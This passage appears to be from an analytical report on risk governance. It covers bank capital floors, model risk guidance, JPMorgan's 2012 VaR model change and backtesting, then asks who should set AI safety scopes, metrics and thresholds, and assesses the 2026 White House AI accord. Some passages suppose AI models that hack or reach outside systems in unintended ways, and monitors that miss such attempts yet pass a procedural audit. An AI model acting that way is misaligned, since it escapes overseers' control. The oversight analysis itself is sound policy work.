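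The European Union has kept internal models and is phasing in the floor, with temporary relief for some loans. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, put the increase in risk-weighted assets from the full floor at €500 billion by 2033, or 8% on average. If a bank's risk-weighted assets rose by 8% and its capital stayed the same, a capital ratio of 15% would fall to about 13.9%.

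That increase may never take full effect. In July 2026 the European Commission said it would review the floor and the treatment of companies without credit ratings (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *European Commission communication on competitiveness in single banking market*). The French supervisor wants permanent changes to the floor, but supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands have resisted (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). Of the options compared in *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026), making the temporary relief permanent would reduce requirements the most by 2033.

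The American decision strengthens the European banks' argument that the floor puts them at a disadvantage. But a bank subject only to a floor can use its own estimates to lower its risk-weighted assets to 72.5% of the standard figure, whereas an American bank would have to use the regulator's credit weights in full. The standard weights, as well as the floor, determine which system is stricter.

Wilkes (2026) reports in *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive* that the European Banking Authority, which advises the Commission, aims to recommend revisions before the end of the year. Langmuir (2026), in *New briefing note*, expects the Commission's legislative package in early 2027.

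## Bank model governance and JPMorgan's 2012 change of risk model

Floors and standard weights limit how much a bad credit model can inflate a bank's capital ratio. But banks also use models to price securities, approve loans and limit traders' losses, and supervisors could hardly write a standard formula for all these uses. From 2011 to 2026, US supervisors relied heavily on guidance about how a bank should check its own models. JPMorgan Chase had such checks in January 2012, when one of its offices exceeded a risk limit and got back under it by changing its risk model.

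### Inventories, validation and effective challenge

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7. It covered any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. The two agencies wanted each bank to keep a firm-wide inventory of its models, including those under development or recently retired. The inventory was to record what each model was for, any restrictions on its use, whether it was working properly and when staff had validated it.

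When a bank reports what share of its models it has validated, it uses its inventory as the total. Suppose a bank uses 500 models and has validated 360, but 100 of the unvalidated ones are missing from its inventory. It can report that it has validated 360 of 400, or 90%, when the true figure is 72%. Validators working from the inventory will never reach the missing models, which may well be the ones that traders built for themselves. The agencies wanted internal auditors to check that the inventory was complete and accurate. They also wanted a bank to list a variant of a model separately if it needed its own validation, since otherwise one validation could appear to cover several different models.

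Validation meant examining a model's design, monitoring how it worked in use and comparing its predictions with what happened. Validators were generally supposed to be people who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in the result. Banks were to review each model at least once a year. When a bank adjusted a model, the agencies recommended testing both the old and new versions against actual results. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the old one.

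The guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the agencies defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get a model changed. It depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on trading profits, and too little influence if the head of trading can ignore them. The agencies also warned that a model's users rarely dispute a result that benefits them.

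Under SR 11-7, each bank set its own "thresholds of acceptability" for model errors and was to fix or rebuild models whose errors consistently exceeded them. The supervisors prescribed much of the process but left the metric and the pass mark to the bank.

### Value at risk

Banks commonly limit traders' risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level, the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 20. If the $100 million figure is instead the VaR at the 99% level, the bank expects a loss that large on about one day in 100.

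VaR depends a good deal on the confidence level. If a portfolio's daily gains and losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million, its VaR is $16.4 million at the 95% level and $23.3 million at the 99% level. Neither figure measures how bad the worst days could be, so a portfolio that loses $25 million on its worst days can have the same VaR as one that loses $2 billion.

A bank also has to estimate how much prices fluctuate and how closely they move together. It usually uses past data, and must choose which data to include and how to weight them. In the bell-curve example, halving the estimated standard deviation would halve the VaR without changing the portfolio.

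### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. In January 2012 this portfolio pushed the office's VaR above its $95 million limit and the whole bank's VaR above its $125 million limit. JPMorgan had set both limits itself, and Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, was among those who approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million.

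At the end of January the office switched to a new VaR model, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. This took the figure from 39% over the office's original limit to 31% under it. If VaR rises in proportion to a portfolio's size, the office could now increase its positions by 44% and stay within that limit, whereas it would have had to cut them by 28% under the old model.

A US Senate subcommittee later found that the credit portfolio's net face value had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year. The trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. In April the bank reported that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model and restated the average as $129 million.

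The new model was only one cause of the losses. Traders chose the positions, and the portfolio also broke other risk limits. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits in the first four months of 2012. In February another measure, which estimates extreme losses over a year, gave a figure of $6.3 billion for the portfolio, and a risk officer dismissed it as "garbage". That figure is close to the final loss partly by coincidence, because the measure describes a very rare bad year and is not a forecast, but it was still a warning that did not depend on VaR. The model change mattered because it removed a limit that would have required the office to shrink its positions or ask for another exception.

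### How the model passed validation

JPMorgan began work on the new model in 2011, before the January breach. Staff in the office believed that the old model overstated their risk, which was a legitimate reason to replace it. The breach also gave them a reason to hurry.

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the Chief Investment Office's judgement, execution and escalation in the first quarter as "poor". The bank's fuller report, in January 2013, found that the employee who developed the model had never built a VaR model before and worked for the office whose risk it would measure. A separate group at the bank reviewed the model, but came under pressure to finish quickly. It required only limited testing against past results and did not analyse the outcome closely enough. It also approved the model although staff had to run it by copying data by hand from one spreadsheet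 to another.

Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that a formula error in one spreadsheet lowered the VaR. The developer had meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, for example, the spreadsheet would show a change of 4.8% (10/210) instead of 9.5% (10/105). The error therefore halved every change, which would also halve the estimated volatility. The new model differed from the old one in other ways too, so the error may not explain the whole fall in VaR.

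SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months. It contained a warning that spreadsheets were particularly prone to error, and the side-by-side test it recommended could have exposed the problem. JPMorgan also had a review group outside the office that wanted the model. In the guidance's terms, the group may have had the competence to challenge the model, but it lacked either the incentive or the influence to delay it. The model's users were also least likely to question an error in this direction.

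Supervisors did not stop the change either. JPMorgan had told the OCC about the breach and the new model, and the Senate subcommittee criticised the OCC for not following up. The bank had an independent review group, and the group had approved the model, so an examiner who checked only those two things would have found no problem.

### The Basel backtest

JPMorgan set the limit, built the model and decided how much testing was enough. Under the Basel rules on capital for trading losses, a bank still builds its own VaR model, but the regulator decides how to test it. In the long-standing version of the test, the supervisor looks at the past 250 trading days, or about a year, and counts the exceptions, which are the days when the bank lost more than its 99% VaR. An accurate model should average about 2.5 exceptions over that period.

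The bank's basic capital requirement for these losses is three times its ten-day VaR, but this multiplier can rise with the number of exceptions. It stays at 3 for four exceptions or fewer (the "green zone"), rises with each exception from five to nine (the "yellow zone"), and reaches its maximum of 4 at ten (the "red zone").

The test detects large understatements much better than small ones. These figures assume that daily results are independent and follow a bell curve:

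| Reported VaR as a share of the true figure | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of staying in the green zone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 89% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 52% |
| 80% | 7.8 | 11% |
| 50% | 31 | Almost none |

A bank that understated its VaR by 10% would have about an even chance of avoiding any penalty, while an honest bank would have an 11% chance of incurring one through bad luck. Raising the number of permitted exceptions would penalize fewer honest banks but also catch fewer that underreport, so the regulator has to choose which error to reduce.

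Even when a bank fails the test, the higher multiplier may not make up for the capital it avoided holding by understating its VaR. A bank with a true VaR of $100 million should hold $300 million of capital at the minimum multiplier of 3. If it reports $50 million, it needs only $150 million at first, and only $200 million once the multiplier reaches its maximum of 4. Because the maximum is a third higher than the minimum, a bank that understates its VaR by more than a quarter still needs less capital than if it had been honest. Supervisors can also make a bank revise its model or stop using it, which is presumably the more serious threat when the understatement is large.

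The penalty also comes late. On the same assumptions, a bank that began reporting half its true VaR would take about 41 trading days, on average, to reach its fifth exception. If it began at the end of January 2012, the fifth exception would come in late March, by which time JPMorgan's credit portfolio had roughly tripled. Supervisors may also suspend the test. When markets fell sharply in early 2020, the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Swiss regulator disregarded first-quarter exceptions in setting capital requirements. This was reasonable, because many exceptions came from an extraordinary shock, but it meant that the fixed threshold did not apply during severe market stress.

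### Evidence that banks underreport trading risk

Trading losses appear within days, so researchers can check VaR estimates sooner than estimates of credit risk. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from some of the largest banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, covering 2002 to 2013. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate 99% model should average 0.63 exceptions. The banks averaged 0.54, which looks slightly cautious. But the average hides large changes over time:

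| Period | Average exceptions per quarter | Multiple of the expected 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2006 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 1.52 | 2.4 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

A crisis, like the German recession, can make an honest bank's model look too optimistic, so these averages do not establish misreporting. Begley and colleagues examined whether banks had more exceptions when they were short of capital and so had more to gain from a low VaR. They compared each bank with itself over time and removed the effects of shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, about twice the overall average. The relationship was stronger at banks with larger trading businesses, after a bank's share price did badly, and when the financial system was under stress.

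A bank that takes more risk should not have more exceptions, because its VaR should rise with its risk. This makes exceptions a better guide to underreporting than the size of a bank's losses. But poor models might cause a bank both to lose capital and to have more exceptions.

To address this, the researchers compared banks just above and just below the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank in the yellow zone already faces both, so it loses less from another exception. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. Model quality probably differs between the two groups, but it is unlikely to change so sharply at a line that regulators drew for other reasons.

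The researchers also found a way that banks may have underreported their risk. A bank's reported VaR should rise when markets become more volatile, but it rose less at banks with low capital. These banks may have been choosing assumptions that lowered their estimates of volatility. If so, each choice might be defensible by itself, as with the loan officers' choices in the German study of credit models.

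### What model changes saved

In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) studied changes of risk model like the one JPMorgan made in 2012. She collected 252 changes that 17 American, Canadian and European banks made to their value-at-risk (VaR) models between 2002 and 2019. At least 146 of the changes, or 58%, lowered the bank's capital requirement. Only three of the 17 banks moved to a stricter model more often than to a looser one.

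Sizova found that banks had far fewer exceptions than expected in calm periods, which suggests that their models were often too cautious. Some changes that lowered the requirement may simply have corrected this. It is more telling that banks with more exceptions over the past year were less likely to report moving to a stricter model. If the penalties worked as intended, these banks should have been the most eager to do so.

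In figures for 11 banks from late 2013 onwards, looser models reduced capital requirements by an average of more than $125 million a quarter, while stricter ones raised them by just over $50 million. Penalties for exceptions cost an average of at least $11 million a quarter across all 17 banks, five of which never faced one. The comparison is rough because the savings are averaged only over quarters in which banks loosened their models, whereas the penalty figure is a minimum and includes many quarters without any penalty. But the gap is wide enough to support Sizova's conclusion that the extra capital charge is a weak deterrent and that much depends on supervisors' other powers.

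She also argues that Basel III makes honest reporting less likely, because it halves the largest addition to the multiplier, from 1 to 0.5. This seems overstated, because Basel III also halves the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5. The maximum penalty is still a third of the basic requirement, which is too small under either set of rules to cancel the savings from a large understatement.

These studies suggest that prescribing a test is not enough if the penalty is small and late. The Basel backtest still produces a count that supervisors and researchers can compare across banks. SR 11-7 produced no such count, because every bank chose its own tests and error limits.

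### The 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge and the main parts of validation, but gives banks more freedom over how to apply them:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
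| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that uses theory to produce estimates | Only "complex" methods; excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |
| Less important models | Lighter checks, but at least an annual review | Bank may deem a model immaterial and only identify and monitor it |
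| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on incentives, authority and reporting lines | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
| Thresholds for error | Set by the bank | Set by the bank |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new definition could raise a bank's validation rate without the bank validating any more models. The bank in the earlier example had validated 360 of the 400 models in its inventory, or 90%. Suppose 50 of the 400 are simple spreadsheets or rule-based tools, and it has validated 20 of them. Once it removes all 50, it has validated 340 of 350, or 97%. If it then deems another 30 models immaterial, including the last ten it has not validated, it can report that it has validated all 320 material models, even though 100 models are still missing from the inventory.

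A bank might have good reasons for each step, because a spreadsheet that adds up branch expenses needs less scrutiny than a model used to set capital. But the bank itself decides what is complex and what is material. A reader who saw the rate rise from 90% to 100% would need both inventories to tell whether the bank had done more work or only changed the denominator.

JPMorgan's 2012 risk model would probably still count as a model under the new guidance, which excludes only simple calculations. It ran on spreadsheets but used a complex statistical method. The step that went wrong, however, was just a subtraction and a division, and a bank that classified each spreadsheet separately might leave such a step out of validation.

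Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison, notes that the agencies also dropped the detailed advice on VaR backtesting and on testing old and new models in parallel. Banks can still do both, and the Basel backtest is a separate requirement. But when a bank replaces a model without a parallel test, examiners no longer have a passage in the guidance to cite.

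### Why the agencies changed it

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The agencies wanted banks to put the most effort into the models that matter most. They now expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier figure was $1 billion, according to Orrick.

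Davis Polk, another law firm, reports that the agencies also wanted to reduce unnecessary burden, and that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. There is a reasonable case for the change. If a bank has ten validators and must fully review 400 models every year, each validator has less than a week and a half per model. The bank might be safer if the validators spent two months on the model that measures its trading losses and ignored dozens of minor ones.

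JPMorgan's experience also somewhat supports the agencies' view that organisational structure is not enough, because its review group was separate from the trading office but still approved a bad model. However, the group failed partly because it gave in to pressure, so the case is a better argument for giving validators more authority than for caring less about who they report to.

The new guidance contains no "enforceable standards", and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot criticize a bank just for having no inventory of its models, but could act if poor control of those models made the bank unsafe. That may be hard to prove before the bank has lost money.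 In January 2012 an examiner could have seen JPMorgan's staff copying figures between spreadsheets, but would have had trouble proving that this endangered a bank of that size.

### Generative and agentic AI

The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants. A bank's own risk management should determine the controls for the excluded systems. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including the excluded kinds.

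One reason to wait is that tests designed for a model that estimates one number may not suit a system that writes reports or carries out transactions. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption, but objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. When several AI agents work on one process, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so an error can spread, and it may be unclear who is responsible for it.

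The article also warns banks against treating the exclusion as permission to do nothing, because examiners can still ask how a bank tests and monitors these systems. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though the agencies had called it guidance. The new document differs from SR 11-7 in explicitly ruling out criticism for non-compliance alone. But the agencies can still act against unsafe practices involving AI systems, so a bank could face action over a poorly controlled system without ever having had specific guidance on how to control it.

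The exclusion also affects the inventory. If a bank replaced a validated credit model with a generative system, the guidance would no longer call for the bank to list or validate the replacement as a model. The bank in the example could then still report that it had validated 100% of its material models (319 of 319), even if nobody had tested the new system.

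## Whether outside bodies should set the parameters

Outside bodies already share some of these choices with companies. Bank regulators wrote the backtest for trading models but let each bank build its own model. New York City set the formula for measuring bias but let employers decide which tools the law covered. The EU listed the duties that auditors must assess and let platforms supply many of the benchmarks. AI developers could also share the choices, possibly with more than one body, because deciding how much risk the public should bear takes different knowledge from designing a test or listing the systems a company runs.

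### Four ways to divide the choices

At present developers make most of the choices and publish them. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, argues that frameworks have to evolve as models improve, and companies can revise their own documents faster than a legislature can revise a law. Companies may also converge on common standards without a regulator. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold for biological risk, which came out of discussions among member companies and other biosafety experts.

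But the industry does not claim that companies should settle everything. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit among the unresolved questions, and says that deciding them "requires inclusive public discourse". This is a large concession, because a risk threshold is such a trade-off. The report also treats the choice of baseline as an open question that common practice across the industry might help to answer.

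Koessler and colleagues report that 16 companies committed at a 2024 summit in South Korea to set out thresholds for intolerable risk. Each company could define its thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model, so all 16 could keep the promise and still leave outsiders unable to tell which was strictest.

The European Union gives developers less freedom. The safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers models that may pose systemic risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that these are currently models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The EU therefore decides which models are covered. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,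 developers still decide how much risk to accept, but they must define measurable risk tiers in advance, so they cannot loosen their tolerance just before a release.

According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must also give the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models, a report on each model's risks before putting it on the market. The AI Office can object to what the developer proposes, and since August 2026 it has also been able to enforce the AI Act, the law behind the Code.

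The Code does more to control when a company sets its risk limit than how strict that limit is. Suppose one developer accepts a one-in-100 chance of some disaster and another accepts one in 10,000, and both set their limits in advance. To reject the first limit as too lenient, the AI Office would need its own view of how much risk is acceptable, a judgment the Code asks the developer to make.

A third arrangement would shift choices to auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define metrics and criteria "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches", and to adjust the scope when problems emerge. The audits would cover the whole company, including internal systems, and examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security breaches, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

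They also propose four AI Assurance Levels for how far readers can rely on an audit. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI in general. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risk across the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

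These levels measure how certain an audit's findings are, not how strict its pass mark is. A Level 4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a model lies on fewer than half of test questions, but that would not make 50% a sensible limit. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors judge companies against their own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. If no regulation sets a pass mark, the threshold still comes from the industry, and even the combined best practices of twelve companies scored little more than half the available marks on SaferAI's scale.

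Auditors also have interests, since the company being audited usually pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms, and would have the government approve its standards. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and more auditing could bring those organisations more work. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, though its safeguards would restrict auditors too.

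In the fourth arrangement, a regulator decides how much harm is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". Whoever sets a threshold must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Better testing can inform these decisions, but someone still has to make them. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where people in schools, hospitals and prisons are at risk, and those limits reflect a judgement about fairness as well as engineering.

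Koessler and colleagues want companies to experiment with risk thresholds now and regulators to explore them. For now, they would let a threshold inform a release decision but not determine it, which makes the fourth arrangement a longer-term aim.

| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who sets the metric | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers set and publish everything | Developer | Developer | Developer |
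| EU Code of Practice | Law decides which models count | Mostly the developer | Developer, in advance, with a regulator able to object |
| Auditors set criteria | Auditor, across the whole company | Auditor | Company policy, regulation and best practice |
| Regulator sets acceptable risk | Not settled | Developer or assessor estimates risk | Regulator |

Two other proposals involve outsiders but don't clearly give them control over the scope, the measure or the pass mark. The compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe would test whether a developer follows its framework, but the developer would still write it. Anthropic's policy goes further, stating that third parties would ideally judge whether a developer has made a strong argument for safety. A reviewer with no written criterion has to supply one, and two competent reviewers might set different pass marks, so whoever chooses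 the reviewer is in effect choosing the pass mark.

### Objections to outside parameters

A strong objection to outside metrics is that fixed numbers go out of date. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research saturated by August 2026, and a regulator that had required them would now be collecting largely uninformative scores. Numerical limits on scope can also become outdated. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a developer could match today's 10^25-operation model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. An equally dangerous model would then fall below a 10^25-operation threshold.

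A limit on harm goes out of date much more slowly, because a death is as bad in 2030 as in 2026, whatever model contributed to it. Koessler and colleagues list this as an advantage of risk thresholds, which do not lock in safety measures that may prove premature. Sometimes an old number is even an advantage. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, so a series of small increases in danger cannot shift it.

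Numbers that go out of date can be reviewed on a schedule, and the company does not have to be the reviewer. An outside body could revise a test every year and publish results under both the old and new versions for the first year, so that readers could tell whether a model had improved or the test had become easier.

Companies may also train their models for a test they know. Suppose a regulator publishes 1,000 harmful prompts and a developer trains its model to refuse them. The model might then answer 1% of the published prompts and still answer 6% of similar new ones. If the pass mark allowed at most 2%, the model would pass without being safe.

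But this is a poor argument for leaving metrics to developers, because a company knows its own test better than anyone else's. An outsider can publish the rules and keep the questions secret. A model that answers 6% of prompts on average would answer about 18 of 300 new ones, and the chance that it would answer six or fewer, and so pass, is well under 1%. Outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes, just as they could not check xAI's internal test sets, but an auditor could release each set after using it.

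Known boundaries also cause problems for scope and thresholds. To stay outside a rule, a developer could stop training just short of 10^25 operations, just as a New York employer could give its hiring tool slightly less weight. Results may also cluster just under a pass mark. Keeping the boundaries secret would be unfair and hard to reconcile with the rule of law. It would be better to base the rule on what a system can do and to require a margin wider than the test's likely error.

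President Trump made a version of the third objection after meeting the developers in September, when he told reporters that frontier models are very complex and hard for somebody from outside to get into (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Regulators do lack information, and this is the biggest problem for setting the scope, because an outsider cannot list internal models that nobody has disclosed. It also affects metrics, since a test written without knowledge of a system's weak points may miss them.

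Outsiders can, however, obtain much of this information. METR, for example, used Anthropic's internal data to reach a more informative estimate than the company had published. Brundage and colleagues would extend such access to model internals, training processes, computing budgets and governance records. Doing this everywhere would be expensive, and the public may still miss a lot, as Anthropic's redactions show.

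Developers have much less of an advantage in setting risk thresholds. An engineer at OpenAI may know far more than an official about how GPT-5.3-Codex finds software flaws, but that does not qualify the engineer to decide how many people such a model may put at risk. The difficulty returns when someone converts the threshold into a level of capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allows a model to raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by 0.1 percentage points. If 100 people a year would try to use the model for an attack, the limit on how much it can raise each person's chance of success is about 0.001 points. If ten would try, the limit is about 0.01 points each.

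A developer that estimates 10 attempts when the true number is 100 loosens its capability threshold tenfold without changing the regulator's figure. Banks were in much the same position when the regulator set the capital ratio and they estimated default rates. A regulator that sets only the threshold should therefore expect the dispute to be about the estimates instead, and needs a way to check them.

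Another possible response to the information problem is to let courts hold companies liable after harm has occurred. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as favouring "robust legal liability", along with regulation and changes to the competitive race. A company that had to pay for all the damage it caused would have a reason to choose sound parameters, even if nobody checked them. This could work well for frequent harms with a clear cause, but it would work badly for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth, or one in which nobody could trace the attacker's knowledge to a particular model.

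The last objection is that companies may capture the body that sets the standard, and there is good evidence for this concern. Software vendors lobbied New York City for narrower definitions, and audit firms and platforms recommended the approach to benchmarks that the Commission later adopted. A captured standard can be worse than none, because a company can cite an official rule in its defence. Strict standards can also help incumbents if smaller rivals cannot afford to meet them.

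Leaving the parameters with the company does not avoid this problem, because a company that writes its own rule has no need to lobby anyone. An outside body at least has to adopt one rule for everybody, and other people can usually see the draft and object. They are more likely to object to a threshold than to a definition, because most people can understand the difference between one death in a million and one in 10,000, but few would notice a change in what counts as "large-scale internal deployment".

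| Objection | Scope | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers go out of date | Holds for limits on training compute | Holds strongly | Holds for benchmark scores, but hardly for levels of harm |
| Companies prepare for known rules | Holds near the boundary | Holds if the questions are public | Holds near the pass mark |
| Regulators lack information | Holds strongly | Holds without deep access | Weak for acceptable harm, stronger for the capability level that follows from it |
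| Companies capture the standard | Holds, because definitions attract little attention | Holds, because few people can follow the details | Holds less, because the public can understand the choice |

On this evidence, the case for outside control is strongest for risk thresholds. Developers have no special claim to decide how much danger other people should accept, and their own industry body says the public should take part in that decision. Regulators cannot yet rely on risk thresholds alone, because nobody can estimate the risks well enough. But they could state an acceptable level of risk and ask developers to explain how their capability thresholds keep risk below it.

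A legislature is less suited to setting metrics than auditors or a standards body, because metrics need frequent revision and close knowledge of the systems. Developers should be able to propose tests and correct factual errors. They could also run additional tests of their own, but should not be able to substitute them for the common test.

Scope is the hardest parameter to hand to an outside body, because the company holds the list of systems. But the outside body can require an audit to cover every system unless the company gives a reason to leave one out. The company can then still use its knowledge of the systems to justify exclusions. Under New York's law, by contrast, an employer that considers its software exempt does not have to explain why to anyone.

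### The White House accord

The Trump administration and six developers have chosen an arrangement close to the first of the four. On 29 September 2026, the president signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company leaders had drafted the list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies therefore wrote both their commitment to be audited and the standards they will be audited against.

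The accord contains four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. In December the companies agreed dates for them with the administration's AI task force:

| Commitment | Date | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the standards require |
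| An internal team that checks the controls and has problems fixed | 31 December 2026 | Who is on the team and how it tests the controls |
| An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | Whom to hire, and for how broad an assessment |
| An independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | How the committee judges compliance |

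Some of this is useful. The controls must cover training as well as deployment, so they should apply to unreleased models. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. An internal team to check the controls would be progress for any company without an internal audit.

The scope is otherwise loose. The accord mentions "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and a company could reasonably read "like" as including or excluding automated AI research. The accord also doesn't cover Microsoft and Amazon, which have safety frameworks but are not among its six signatories.

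The most important words are probably "operating as intended", the test the external auditor has to apply. The company decides what each control is intended to do. Suppose it designs a monitor to catch 60% of a model's attempts to reach outside systems, and the monitor catches 61%. The control is working as intended, although it misses 39%. An auditor could say that 60% is far too low, but the commitment does not require an opinion on that. As written, it requires a review closer to a procedural compliance check than to an external assessment of risk.

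The December statement used broader language. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying that each company will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who took this literally would have to consider whether the models were safe, not just whether the controls worked as the company had planned. Since the pledges are voluntary, nobody outside the companies can require the broader reading.

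The dates do not guarantee an early result either. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on New Year's Eve, receive no report in 2027 and still meet every deadline. Its board committee could also meet on 31 January, the deadline for the minimum standards, and review compliance with rules that had been in force only a few hours.

One possible advantage of hiring the auditor a month before the standards are due is that the auditor could criticise a draft while the company can still change it. But an auditor who helps write the standards may be reluctant to find fault with them later. A company could avoid this by asking one firm to advise on the draft and another to do the audit.

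Under the four commitments, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board. No company has a role in checking another, although Trump said they would be "policing each other", according to Scribner and colleagues. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors.

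Some of the most detailed criticism has come from people with a stake in the audit business. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns that an assessor might accept a narrow scope, issue a favourable report and leave customers thinking it had approved the whole system. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and face independent quality checks.

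Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules for auditors. It argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careful auditors from losing work to careless ones. If one firm offered a six-month assessment with access to internal models and another offered three weeks of interviews for a tenth of the price, both would satisfy the accord. A company that only wanted to comply would have little reason to pay for the longer assessment.

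Both firms might profit from the rules they propose. Accreditation would favour established assurance firms over newcomers, and perhaps over research groups such as METR that know more about models than about formal assurance. Desai accepts, however, that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. The point about scope is still sound, and the New York and EU audits support it. The case for requiring accreditation is weaker, because BDO is an established accounting firm and still relied on X's definitions.

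The accord could become binding, since Free Press Journal reports that it leaves room for later legislation, and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was only a start. But if Congress copied the current wording into law, it would mainly give legal force to whatever each company intended, as California's Senate Bill 53 does with published frameworks. Adding an agreed scope and a common test would be more valuable than adding a penalty for missing a deadline.

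### Partial remedies

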